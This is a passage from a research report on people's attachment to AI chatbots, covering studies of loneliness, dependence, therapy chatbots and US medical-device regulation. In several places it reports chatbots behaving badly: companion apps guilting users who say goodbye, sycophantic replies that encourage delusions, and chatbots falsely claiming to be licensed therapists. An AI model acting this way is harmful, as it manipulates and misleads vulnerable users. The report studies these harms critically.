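People may become attached to software they know is software because confiding in it carries little risk. Lin and Hou interviewed seven undergraduates who used ChatGPT regularly and were in romantic relationships. One said they didn't worry about hurting the AI's feelings, and another told it things they would never tell their partner. Students who considered themselves uneasy with closeness used ChatGPT to avoid being vulnerable with a partner, while those at ease with closeness used it to sort out their thoughts. All seven knew its limits, and one called it "still just a machine". A sample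 this small can only illustrate the pattern, especially since the students chose their own attachment style after a short briefing.

In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), several users of companion apps said that friendliness, attentiveness and casual language made them share more than they normally would. One contrasted this with ChatGPT, which they called "the very intelligent box that I put information into".

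Talking with an AI about personal matters increases reliance on it. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or British politics with an AI. They defined reliance as wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, act on its advice or use information from it. Reliance was about 7 points higher in the emotional group after one week and 10 points higher after four. The difference in comfort with disclosure grew from about 4 points to 9.

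*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who disclosed a lot at the start were still more likely to disclose a year later, but they did not use the chatbot more intensively or more for companionship. This counts against a simple model in which each disclosure leads to a closer bond. It doesn't contradict the experiment, which changed what people talked about and didn't measure how open they were by nature.

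### A shared history

Memory lets a chatbot continue an old conversation in a new one. Users often say this is when it began to feel like a relationship, and participants in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* linked memory to gradually sharing more.

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 students talked to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten days. The agent retrieved pieces of earlier conversations and opened each session with something from the last one. When students felt that the agent remembered them better than usual, they tended to be more comfortable disclosing personal things in the next session, and this comfort went with greater enjoyment. Sessions that merely felt pleasant and natural were not followed by the same increase in comfort.

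However, every student had the same memory system, so the system alone can't explain why some felt better remembered than others. Familiarity, enjoyment and disclosure in one session predicted how well remembered a student felt in the next. The measure also averaged two questions, whether the agent remembered past conversations and whether it "understands me". A student who already liked the agent might well rate it highly on both.

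Kirk and colleagues tested this more decisively by giving only some participants a model with access to their earlier chats. Participants rated that model's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without access. Memory had mostly no effect on attachment, although it moved people about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend". Among people whose model had no access to earlier chats, those with a warm version rated it as about 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. A friendly manner can apparently make people feel known. Four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter much, so the study doesn't rule out a larger effect of memory over years.

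People who are already attached care about memory. In Anthropic's data, some users who treated Claude as a spouse or partner wrote "memory files" containing its name, their anniversary and the history of the relationship, to carry its identity from one chat to the next. Users can also erase what the software remembers, which they can't do with a person. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a woman who had developed feelings for her Replika. She asked it whether unconditional love meant that it should advise her to delete the app, and it replied that it wanted a holiday of a week or two. Heartbroken, she begged it to forgive her and then erased the conversation from its memory.

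### Daily use

How much a chatbot is part of someone's daily life predicts later attachment better than how much they confide in it. In the year-long study, Zhang and colleagues measured how much Character.AI was part of people's daily lives. People who scored one standard deviation higher at the start scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on companionship use a year later, and higher on disclosure by slightly less than that. Conversely, people who began with companionship as their main use later used the chatbot more intensively.

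The study was observational and nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, so it does not establish that this is a spiral. Loneliness or free time could increase both kinds of use. The overall shift was also small. Among the 331 participants still using chatbots, the share describing theirs as a supportive companion rose from 40.2% to 42.3%, while the share calling it a tool, assistant or system fell from 43.8% to 40.5%.

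In the British experiment, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the separation between "liking" and "wanting" seen in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one will lead one more of them to show this pattern.

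The study also included a measure of attachment that did not depend on ratings. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Politeness explains some of the goodbyes, but it would presumably apply after one conversation too.

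Most of the participants showed no sign of dependence, and regular use is not evidence of a bond. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a controlled study in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion at a four-week follow-up. Someone can do a crossword every morning without turning to it for comfort. Questionnaires are designed to distinguish attachment from dependence. Some items in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cover turning to a companion for comfort and assurance, which is close to attachment as defined here. Others, about spending more time than intended or becoming restless if barred from using it, are closer to dependence.

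### Naming the relationship

Companion apps let users choose a role from a menu, while users of a general assistant have to invent one. Manoli and colleagues asked survey participants to rank 16 possible roles for their chatbot. ChatGPT users put "assistant" and "tool" at the top, and Replika users put "friend" first. But "advisor" ranked high for both groups, and Replika users ranked "assistant" and "partner" equally. One woman had two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

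People can become attached to a general assistant even when it isn't playing an invented character. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using a Claude model to rate them so that no one had to read users' chats. They grouped 4,150 conversations that showed moderate or severe attachment. The AI's most common role in these was substitute therapist, followed by romantic partner. In the vast majority, the user was attached to the AI itself, while a smaller share involved a character with its own name and backstory.

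This finding partly reflects Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell as a cast of characters. The balance would presumably be different on Character.AI. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation in isolation, and the model that rated the conversations makes mistakes. Still, the finding makes it hard to treat attachment as a side effect of role-play that a company could remove by banning romantic characters.

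Many users who describe such a relationship still say there is no person on the other side. Manoli and colleagues call this "bounded personhood". A divorced man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her. He took her for walks in a real park, on his phone, but said it wasn't the same as holding hands with a human being. Another user wanted to keep the right to turn Replika off.

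However, 27.7% of Replika users and 8.9% of ChatGPT users in the survey thought that some AI was already sentient. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, participants in the British experiment gave slightly more credence to the idea that AI is conscious, by about 5 points out of 100, though most still rejected it. A single conversation had no such effect. Designing software to build attachment can therefore influence what users believe about it, so those beliefs are not a fixed defence against the design.

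### Teenagers

The randomised trials above enrolled adults, so the evidence on how teenagers become attached is weaker. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 3,930 posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, selected from 895,600 posts in 260 Reddit communities. A language model inferred age from clues such as references to parents, teachers and exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, it was usually right when it labelled a writer as a teenager, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers.

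The young people in these posts described finding comfort, recognition, and a place to explore their identity or rehearse a difficult conversation. They also described schoolwork that suffered and an attachment they couldn't control. Some complained that a character had drifted into a romantic or sexual role they didn't want. Knowing that they were talking to software did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation or grief.

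Namvarpour and colleagues propose that three features together make the relationship feel mutual: the chatbot responds to what the user has just said, remembers past conversations, and seems to be a particular person. This fits the evidence from adults well on replies and persona, but less well on memory. Their search favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the study can show what a troubled attachment is like for a teenager but not how many teenagers have one. It also can't show whether teenagers become attached more easily than adults.

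### The therapeutic alliance with a health chatbot

Makers of health chatbots count a bond with the user as an advantage and call it a *therapeutic alliance*, a term borrowed from psychology. In the standard account, set out by the psychologist Edward Bordin in 1979, a patient and therapist form an alliance when they agree on the goals of treatment, agree on what each will do to reach them, and trust and like each other. Attachment, as this report uses the term, overlaps only with the last of these three parts. A person who uses a general assistant as a substitute therapist may feel a strong bond with it without ever agreeing on a goal.

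Researchers usually measure the alliance with a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, whose short form has four items for each part. For software, they replace "my therapist" with the product's name. In 2021, researchers at the company behind Woebot reported that about 36,000 users, within days of starting, gave the chatbot bond scores similar to those in published studies of human therapy.

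The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because it sets one group of app users beside patients from other studies, in other conditions. On some items, patients also rate whether they feel liked or appreciated by the therapist. They can be right or wrong about a human therapist, but if Woebot likes nobody, a high score on these items reflects a false impression. The scale measures what users feel, but it doesn't distinguish a useful working relationship from the false sense of alliance that the American Psychological Association warns about.

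App makers have a clinical reason to want high bond scores, since a strong alliance between patient and therapist predicts success in human therapy. They can reasonably hope that the same holds for an app, but a good bond score in the first week does not prove that the app reduces depression.

There is also a commercial reason, because attached users keep using the software. In *Trusting and staying with AI doctors*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed 233 users of medical chatbots in China. People who used the "AI doctor" more reported more trust in its competence and more emotional attachment to it, and both were associated with a stronger intention to keep using it. Attachment accounted for more of the link between use and this intention than trust did. Because everyone answered a single survey, the findings can't establish which of these came first.

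Wang and colleagues also asked users about their anxiety over technology. The link between using the chatbot and trusting its competence differed between anxious and calmer users, but the link between use and attachment did not differ significantly. They suggest that anxiety interferes with deliberate judgement of the system's reliability, while closeness develops more automatically. If they are right, a patient could doubt a chatbot's medical advice and still grow attached to the chatbot.

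## What attachment does to users

Talking to a chatbot often lifts a person's mood for a while, and using one built for therapy for a few weeks can ease depression. There is much less evidence that chatbots make people less lonely, and some evidence that they replace human company. How far to trust each finding depends largely on how the researchers got it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign chatbots at random, so a difference between the groups at the end probably comes from the chatbot. People in a survey have already chosen whether to use a chatbot, and whatever led to that choice may also explain how they feel.

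Researchers can assign trial participants a style of chatbot or a number of weeks of use, but they can't assign attachment, which only some participants develop. Even the best trials therefore provide better evidence about the effects of using a chatbot than about the effects of being attached to one.

### A month of daily conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial divided 981 participants into nine groups, one for each combination of three formats and three kinds of conversation. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

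By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so chatbot use may not have caused these changes. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain them.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent than their starting scores predicted. These links were small, and the one with dependence was the strongest. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so this result, like a survey's, doesn't establish that longer use caused the changes. Someone whose month was going badly might have talked for longer.

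The randomly assigned conditions made little difference. In the March 2025 paper, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. However, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a second abstract for the same trial, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The advantage of voice over text mentioned earlier may therefore not be real. The trial was also a mild test of attachment, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day and their average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

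The British experiment that varied a model's warmth is better evidence, because its warmer versions did increase attachment. Before and after the four weeks, Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The warmer versions made no detectable difference to emotional health compared with the colder ones. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores differ), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. An average effect much larger than 0.05 in either direction is therefore unlikely. Social health did not change detectably either.

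People felt better right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. They also felt less understood over time, even as they grew sadder at parting.

After a month, participants assigned to discuss emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This difference doesn't show that the emotional conversations did harm, because those participants were about the same as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while the people who discussed politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest an opportunity cost, meaning that people could have spent the time on something better for them. This is tentative because they did not randomly assign people between the month-long and one-off studies. An average across a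 cross-section of British adults can also hide a few people in serious trouble.

### A stranger, a word game or nothing at all

How much a chatbot appears to help depends on what the comparison group does. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants used a chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were then less lonely than a control group. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, and the analysis included only people who completed all seven days. The relief after a conversation is probably real, but the decline over the week may come partly from answering the same questions every day.

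In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people were randomly assigned either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or human relationships. Participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. This may indicate who responds to a companion, but the desire for connection was not randomly assigned, so the study can't show that it caused the larger effects.

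In another trial, at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around nine percent. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, though students reported less negative mood after chatting than after writing.

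Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person, and Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suspects that chatbot conversations lack a chance to give support. First-year students also have potential friends all around them. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says a chatbot companion might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

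Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. About half the participants stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by about 0.10 standard deviations, met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly.

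Few of these people were giving up an AI companion. More than four in five used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their conversation topics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had been replacing small exchanges, such as asking a coworker a question. In comments from the two-week group, 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

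Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. But only 442 participants answered that survey, including 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group, and those who answered may not be typical. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have expected to see more of other people. Even so, the trial is a reason not to blame all lost human contact on attachment, since people who use AI as a tool can lose some too.

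An AI's constant agreement may make human company less satisfying. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one three-week study of a representative sample of Americans, users of a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and grew less satisfied with their real social interactions. When people could choose between styles of reply, most preferred the sycophantic one because they felt understood, not for the quality of its advice.

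Kirk and colleagues found no comparable loss of social health. But they varied the chatbot's warmth, and a warm chatbot can still disagree with the user. Satisfaction with conversations may also change sooner than a person's general loneliness or number of contacts.

### Chatbots built for treatment

The clearest benefit in these trials came from Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on expert-written dialogues between therapists and patients. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Half received the chatbot and daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list.

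Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that depression scores fell by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale among people using the Therabot chatbot and by 2.63 among those on a waiting list, a benefit of 3.5 points. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also fell further with Therabot, and the advantage remained at eight weeks.

People on a waiting list know they aren't getting treatment, so the comparison can't separate the effects of Therabot's techniques from those of daily attention or the expectation of getting better. Heinz and colleagues want future trials to include an active comparison. Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist, but the caution about Woebot's scores applies here too.

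*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of adults over three weeks. One group of 44 had access to ChatMind, an app that delivers a brief form of talking therapy, another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. On a standard depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved relative to the third, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot group improved significantly on a second depression questionnaire, or on anxiety or wellbeing.

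Sorting products by their stated purpose is harder to justify if a general assistant does as well as a therapy app. But the pilot was too small to rule out an important difference between them. Only 17 of the 44 ChatMind users completed every session, compared with 38 of the 60 ChatGPT users. Kuta and colleagues also excluded people in psychiatric treatment and recruited partly through another app from ChatMind's parent company. The trial is some evidence that talking through a problem with a general assistant can help for a few weeks, but it provides little evidence about the effects on someone with severe depression, or someone who does this every night for a year.

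### Whether the loneliness came first

Surveys reach people who have used companions for months or years, unlike the trials described here. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and found lower wellbeing among those who used the app mainly for companionship. The association was sizeable (a coefficient of −0.48), and it was stronger among people who used the app intensively or told it more about themselves. Yet across all users, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing, so time spent on the app can't fully explain the lower wellbeing among companionship users.

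People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use the app for companionship. Their isolation could have caused both their companionship use and their low wellbeing. A single survey can't establish a causal effect, although the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests one. Zhang and colleagues also found no evidence that companionship use changed the link between a small social network and low wellbeing.

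In a year-long follow-up, Zhang and colleagues questioned the same people again. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing once the team accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use. But people who were still heavily involved with chatbots at the end had lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with others in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between heavy involvement and lower wellbeing.

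The result fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but it also fits other explanations. The same final survey measured later chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing. Someone who fell out with a group of friends in the spring, felt miserable and started talking to a chatbot more would give the same answers as someone whose chatbot use had replaced time with friends.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn tried to separate the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. They surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation.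 On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Both effects may be real, though the evidence that disconnected people seek out chatbots rests on the better measure. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

Two surveys in China suggest a benefit. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few social ties and 0.7 among those with many.

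This pattern fits Dunn's claim that isolated people have the most to gain. It would also appear if the older people who take up conversational AI are more outgoing or better supported in ways the survey missed. Among the users, each additional point on a scale of emotional dependence was associated with about 0.75 points more loneliness. Dependence may make users lonelier, but lonelier users may also become more dependent. Using a chatbot for company and depending on it emotionally had opposite associations with loneliness, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

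Trials could settle whether AI systems reduce loneliness in older adults, but so far they are tiny. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials, with 95 people in the treatment groups and 95 in the control groups. The average effect on loneliness was −0.67 standard deviations, favouring the AI systems, but the confidence interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23, which is compatible with either a huge benefit or a serious harm.

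The other Chinese survey, *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026), measured attachment itself. Among 612 users of companion apps, the more attached ones were less lonely, happier and clearer about who they were. These qualities were in turn associated with more social activity offline. But the analysis included only users, so it may have missed people who quit because they found a companion useless or upsetting. Those who enjoy an app may also become attached to it because it suits them.

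The Chinese and American results don't necessarily conflict. A widower in Guangzhou who talks to an assistant in the afternoon differs in age, product and alternatives from a young adult who spends the night in a role-play on Character.AI. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers have documented dependence and lost human contact in some groups of users, but have not worked out how much of either chatbots cause across the population.

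### When a user tries to leave

A company can also exploit the bond deliberately. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In the apps that put emotional pressure on users, more than a third of the replies did so. A chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something they would miss, or carry on as if they had not said goodbye. One wellness app in the audit did none of this, so developers can evidently avoid it.

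The team then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, some of whom received manipulative farewells after a chat. The most effective of these led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages as a neutral farewell did. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The tactics also carried a commercial risk, because people who felt manipulated were more inclined to stop using the app.

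These participants had only just started using the chatbot. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year, and already feels guilty about leaving it alone, might find the same message much harder to ignore, but the experiments don't measure that. They show that extra minutes of use are a poor sign of satisfaction.

A curt farewell also has drawbacks. At the end of the British experiment, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A companion can presumably acknowledge the goodbye kindly and let the person leave.

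### When a user is in crisis

People who confide in a chatbot may tell it about suicidal thoughts before they tell anyone else. It then has to recognise the danger, avoid making things worse and direct the person to human help. Purpose-built chatbots can also fail at this. In the Therabot trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Therabot therefore achieved its good results under staff supervision, which users of companion apps usually don't have.

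ChatMind had an automatic detector for language about self-harm, which directed users to national helplines, while the ChatGPT group relied on that product's own safeguards. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents in either group. The trial had about a hundred chatbot users and no psychiatric patients, so it could easily have missed a rare but serious failure.

Researchers have tested crisis responses more directly by posing as users in trouble. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, and Stanford researchers posed as teenagers on several companion apps and concluded that nobody under 18 should use such apps. In a *JAMA Network Open* study later that year, Ryan Brewster and colleagues presented 25 consumer chatbots with simulated adolescent health emergencies. The general assistants responded appropriately much more often than the companion apps,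 which is a serious problem because companion apps are the ones that invite people to confide.

General assistants have weaknesses too. In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Clinicians had already rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions directly and never directly answered the most dangerous ones. Between those extremes, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish higher risks from lower ones. These intermediate questions matter because people in distress often write ambiguous messages.

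Companies have since replaced many of the models in these tests, and newer ones may do better. But a good answer to a blunt question would not show how a companion responds when a user it has talked to for months mentions in passing that they no longer see the point of things.

### How agreement can feed a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. It might begin, for example, with a suspicion that strangers are sending coded messages. A friend would probably look puzzled or ask about other explanations, but a sycophantic chatbot may call the suspicion perceptive and help look for the code. The user returns with more examples, and the chatbot bases its next reply on a conversation that now includes its own encouragement. The chat-log research described earlier found the same pattern.

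Attachment could make this worse in two ways. A user who feels that the chatbot understands them has a reason to trust its judgement, and one who already prefers its advice is less likely to raise the idea with someone who would object. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues support parts of this account, since people felt most understood by sycophantic AI and came to seek its advice more. But the participants were ordinary users with ordinary problems, and the results did not depend on anyone becoming delusional.

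Much of the evidence about delusions comes from case reports and case series, in which clinicians describe one or more patients in detail. A good report can establish that a person's beliefs grew more extreme during long conversations, and a transcript can show what the chatbot contributed. Several similar cases can reveal warning signs, such as sleepless nights of chatting or a growing belief that the chatbot has chosen the user for a mission. They can also give a developer enough reason to change a product before anyone has measured the risk.

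A case series can't show how common the problem is, because clinicians write up the patients who reach them and seem remarkable. It also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Psychosis often develops in young adults, many of whom use chatbots, so some will happen to fall ill while using one. The illness can also cause heavy chatbot use, since a person in a manic state may sleep little and talk to a chatbot for hours. If a patient was already ill, the chatbot may have prolonged an episode it did not start.

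To estimate the risk of psychosis from chatbot use, researchers would need to compare rates of new episodes among users and similar non-users, or among users of more and less agreeable versions of a chatbot. They could not ethically assign a flattering chatbot to people at high risk, but they could test whether a version that questions implausible claims protects such people better than the standard one.

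### Why single-reply tests miss slow harm

Developers often judge a chatbot one reply at a time, by having a person or another model rate its answer to a prompt for helpfulness or safety. This works well for errors visible in the reply, such as dangerous medical advice, but badly for a reply such as "I'm always here for you", which is harmless the first time. If a user reads it every night for six months and gradually stops calling their friends, every reply might still pass.

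In the British experiment, the warmer versions lost most of their early lead in engagement over the month. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies typically train models on preferences from single interactions, when this style is most appealing. A month of conversations with a warm version raised people's wish for AI companionship by about 6 points, but a single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later. A one-session test would therefore have shown that the warm versions were popular but missed the growing demand for companionship.

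OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so longer transcripts would help reveal such failures. Testers can look for them by simulating conversations of hundreds of messages, but simulations can't measure effects on real users, such as lost sleep or growing distance from a spouse.

Some harm doesn't appear in chat transcripts, however long they are. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely than newer users when they gave it up, while their usual daily minutes of use made no difference. If AI use had been replacing conversations with colleagues, the chat logs would contain only the questions users asked the software, so researchers had to ask users about the rest of their lives.

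That takes time, and companies change their products quickly. Zhang and colleagues collected data on Character.AI users from September 2024 to May 2026, long enough for a company to replace the model more than once. A company could get answers sooner by giving randomly chosen users, with their consent, a less agreeable or less insistent version and following everyone for several months. It would need to ask how they were sleeping, whom they had seen that week, and whether they had tried and failed to cut down.

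## How medical device rules decide which chatbots are reviewed

Companies have little reason to follow their users for months unless required to. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require makers of many medical devices to show that their products are safe and effective before selling them, and to report harm afterwards. Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends people to use it for. The FDA may therefore never review a companion app with millions of attached users, while the maker of a little-used app for treating insomnia must submit it for review.

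### The definition of a device

American law defines a device as "an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" or similar article with a medical purpose, a definition that plainly treats the product as a tool. The purpose may be to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or a function of the body by other than chemical means. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, explains that the first step is to identify the product's intended use. A chatbot sold to treat depression is therefore a device, whether or not users become attached to it. The maker of a chatbot sold as a friend would say that it is not a device, even if many of its users are depressed.

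The FDA does not have to accept a maker's account of what its product is for. Under the regulation 21 CFR 801.4, intended use means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. The agency can infer that intent from what they say, from the product's design, or from the circumstances in which they distribute it. If an app advertises only friendship but opens with a standard depression questionnaire, teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and offers a character called Psychologist, the FDA could cite that design as evidence that the maker intends the app as treatment.

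The features that encourage attachment would be much weaker evidence of a medical purpose. A warm manner and round-the-clock availability suit a friend as well as a therapist, so the FDA could hardly rely on them alone.

The regulation is less clear about a chatbot's own statements. Researchers have told the FDA that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. The regulation refers to statements by the responsible people and their representatives, and a chatbot is not obviously either. But the company built the system and could stop it from making such claims, so a persistent pattern of them is arguably evidence of design. The argument is weaker when a user wrote the therapist character and the company only hosts it.

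### When the maker knows

Under the regulation, evidence of a product's intended use can also include the maker's knowledge that people use it for a purpose that appears in neither its labelling nor its advertising. However, the FDA will not conclude that a company intends a new use for an authorised device solely because the company knows that healthcare providers use it that way.

The proviso protects a company when doctors use its authorised product for something else, but its wording does not protect the maker of an unauthorised chatbot that customers use as a therapist. Some of these makers plainly know about this use. In Anthropic's own study of conversations that showed attachment, described earlier, the AI's most common role was substitute therapist.

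Still, a company's knowledge of how people use its product is only one kind of evidence. Publishers know that some people read novels to get through a depression, and nobody regards a novel as a medical device. The FDA would probably want a general assistant's design or marketing to suggest a medical use too before treating it as a device.

The gap in the United States is partly due to how the FDA applies the law. One of its rules lets it consider more than a product's label, but according to its briefing, most commercial mental health apps are consumer wellness products that it has neither reviewed nor authorised. Stricter enforcement could bring some of them under review, particularly those that behave like therapists but are advertised as something milder.

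Medical device rules could not cover everything that matters for attachment. To count as a device, a product must be intended to address a disease or other condition, or to affect the body, and loneliness is not a psychiatric diagnosis. A company that openly promised to make people less lonely could therefore argue that its product has no medical purpose. The FDA might reply that mood is a function of the body, but that reasoning would also make comedy films medical devices.

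### Wellness products and enforcement discretion

Congress has excluded software functions for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, provided they are unrelated to a disease or condition. A chatbot that reminds people to go to bed on time would be an example.

The FDA's general wellness policy covers a wider group of low-risk products. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page kept by the maker of a wellness app, reports that the agency reissued the policy on 6 January 2026. The policy does not mention AI. It covers claims about managing stress or staying mentally sharp, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder disqualifies a product. A company can therefore keep its app within the policy by wording its claims carefully, even if the same software would fall outside the policy when marketed as treatment.

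The policy also requires a product to be low-risk, which gives the FDA some room to consider attachment. The 2019 version's examples of products that were too risky were mostly physical, such as implants and tanning lamps, but nothing obvious prevents the agency from deciding that a chatbot that encourages dependence is also too risky. That decision would have limited effect, because a product outside the policy must still meet the definition of a device before the FDA can regulate it, and Congress's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software has no low-risk condition.

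The FDA chooses not to apply its requirements to some products that meet the definition of a medical device, a policy called enforcement discretion. The agency's examples include software that does little, even though its users may be seriously ill. One product offers a "skill of the day" to people with diagnosed psychiatric conditions, who can turn to it when they feel more anxious. Another gives educational information, reminders or motivation to people recovering from addiction.

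Generative AI makes it harder to judge which products need review. A card with a breathing exercise and a chatbot that talks someone through the exercise every night for a year could both be described as offering a coping skill. Unlike the card, the chatbot can change the subject, and the user may come to prefer talking to it over talking to other people. If the FDA looks only at the stated function, it could treat the two alike.

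Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, thinks most generative AI tools on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. She says the FDA has loosened some limits on what counts as wellness but has not changed how it regulates software that is a device.

### What a review would test

If a product is a device, the requirements depend on its risk. The FDA sorts devices into three classes and generally exempts the lowest-risk ones from review before sale. For a low- or moderate-risk device, a company can use the 510(k) route by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no comparable device exists, the company can ask the FDA to create a new category through a De Novo request. High-risk devices need premarket approval, and the company must demonstrate their safety and effectiveness without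 relying on equivalence to another device.

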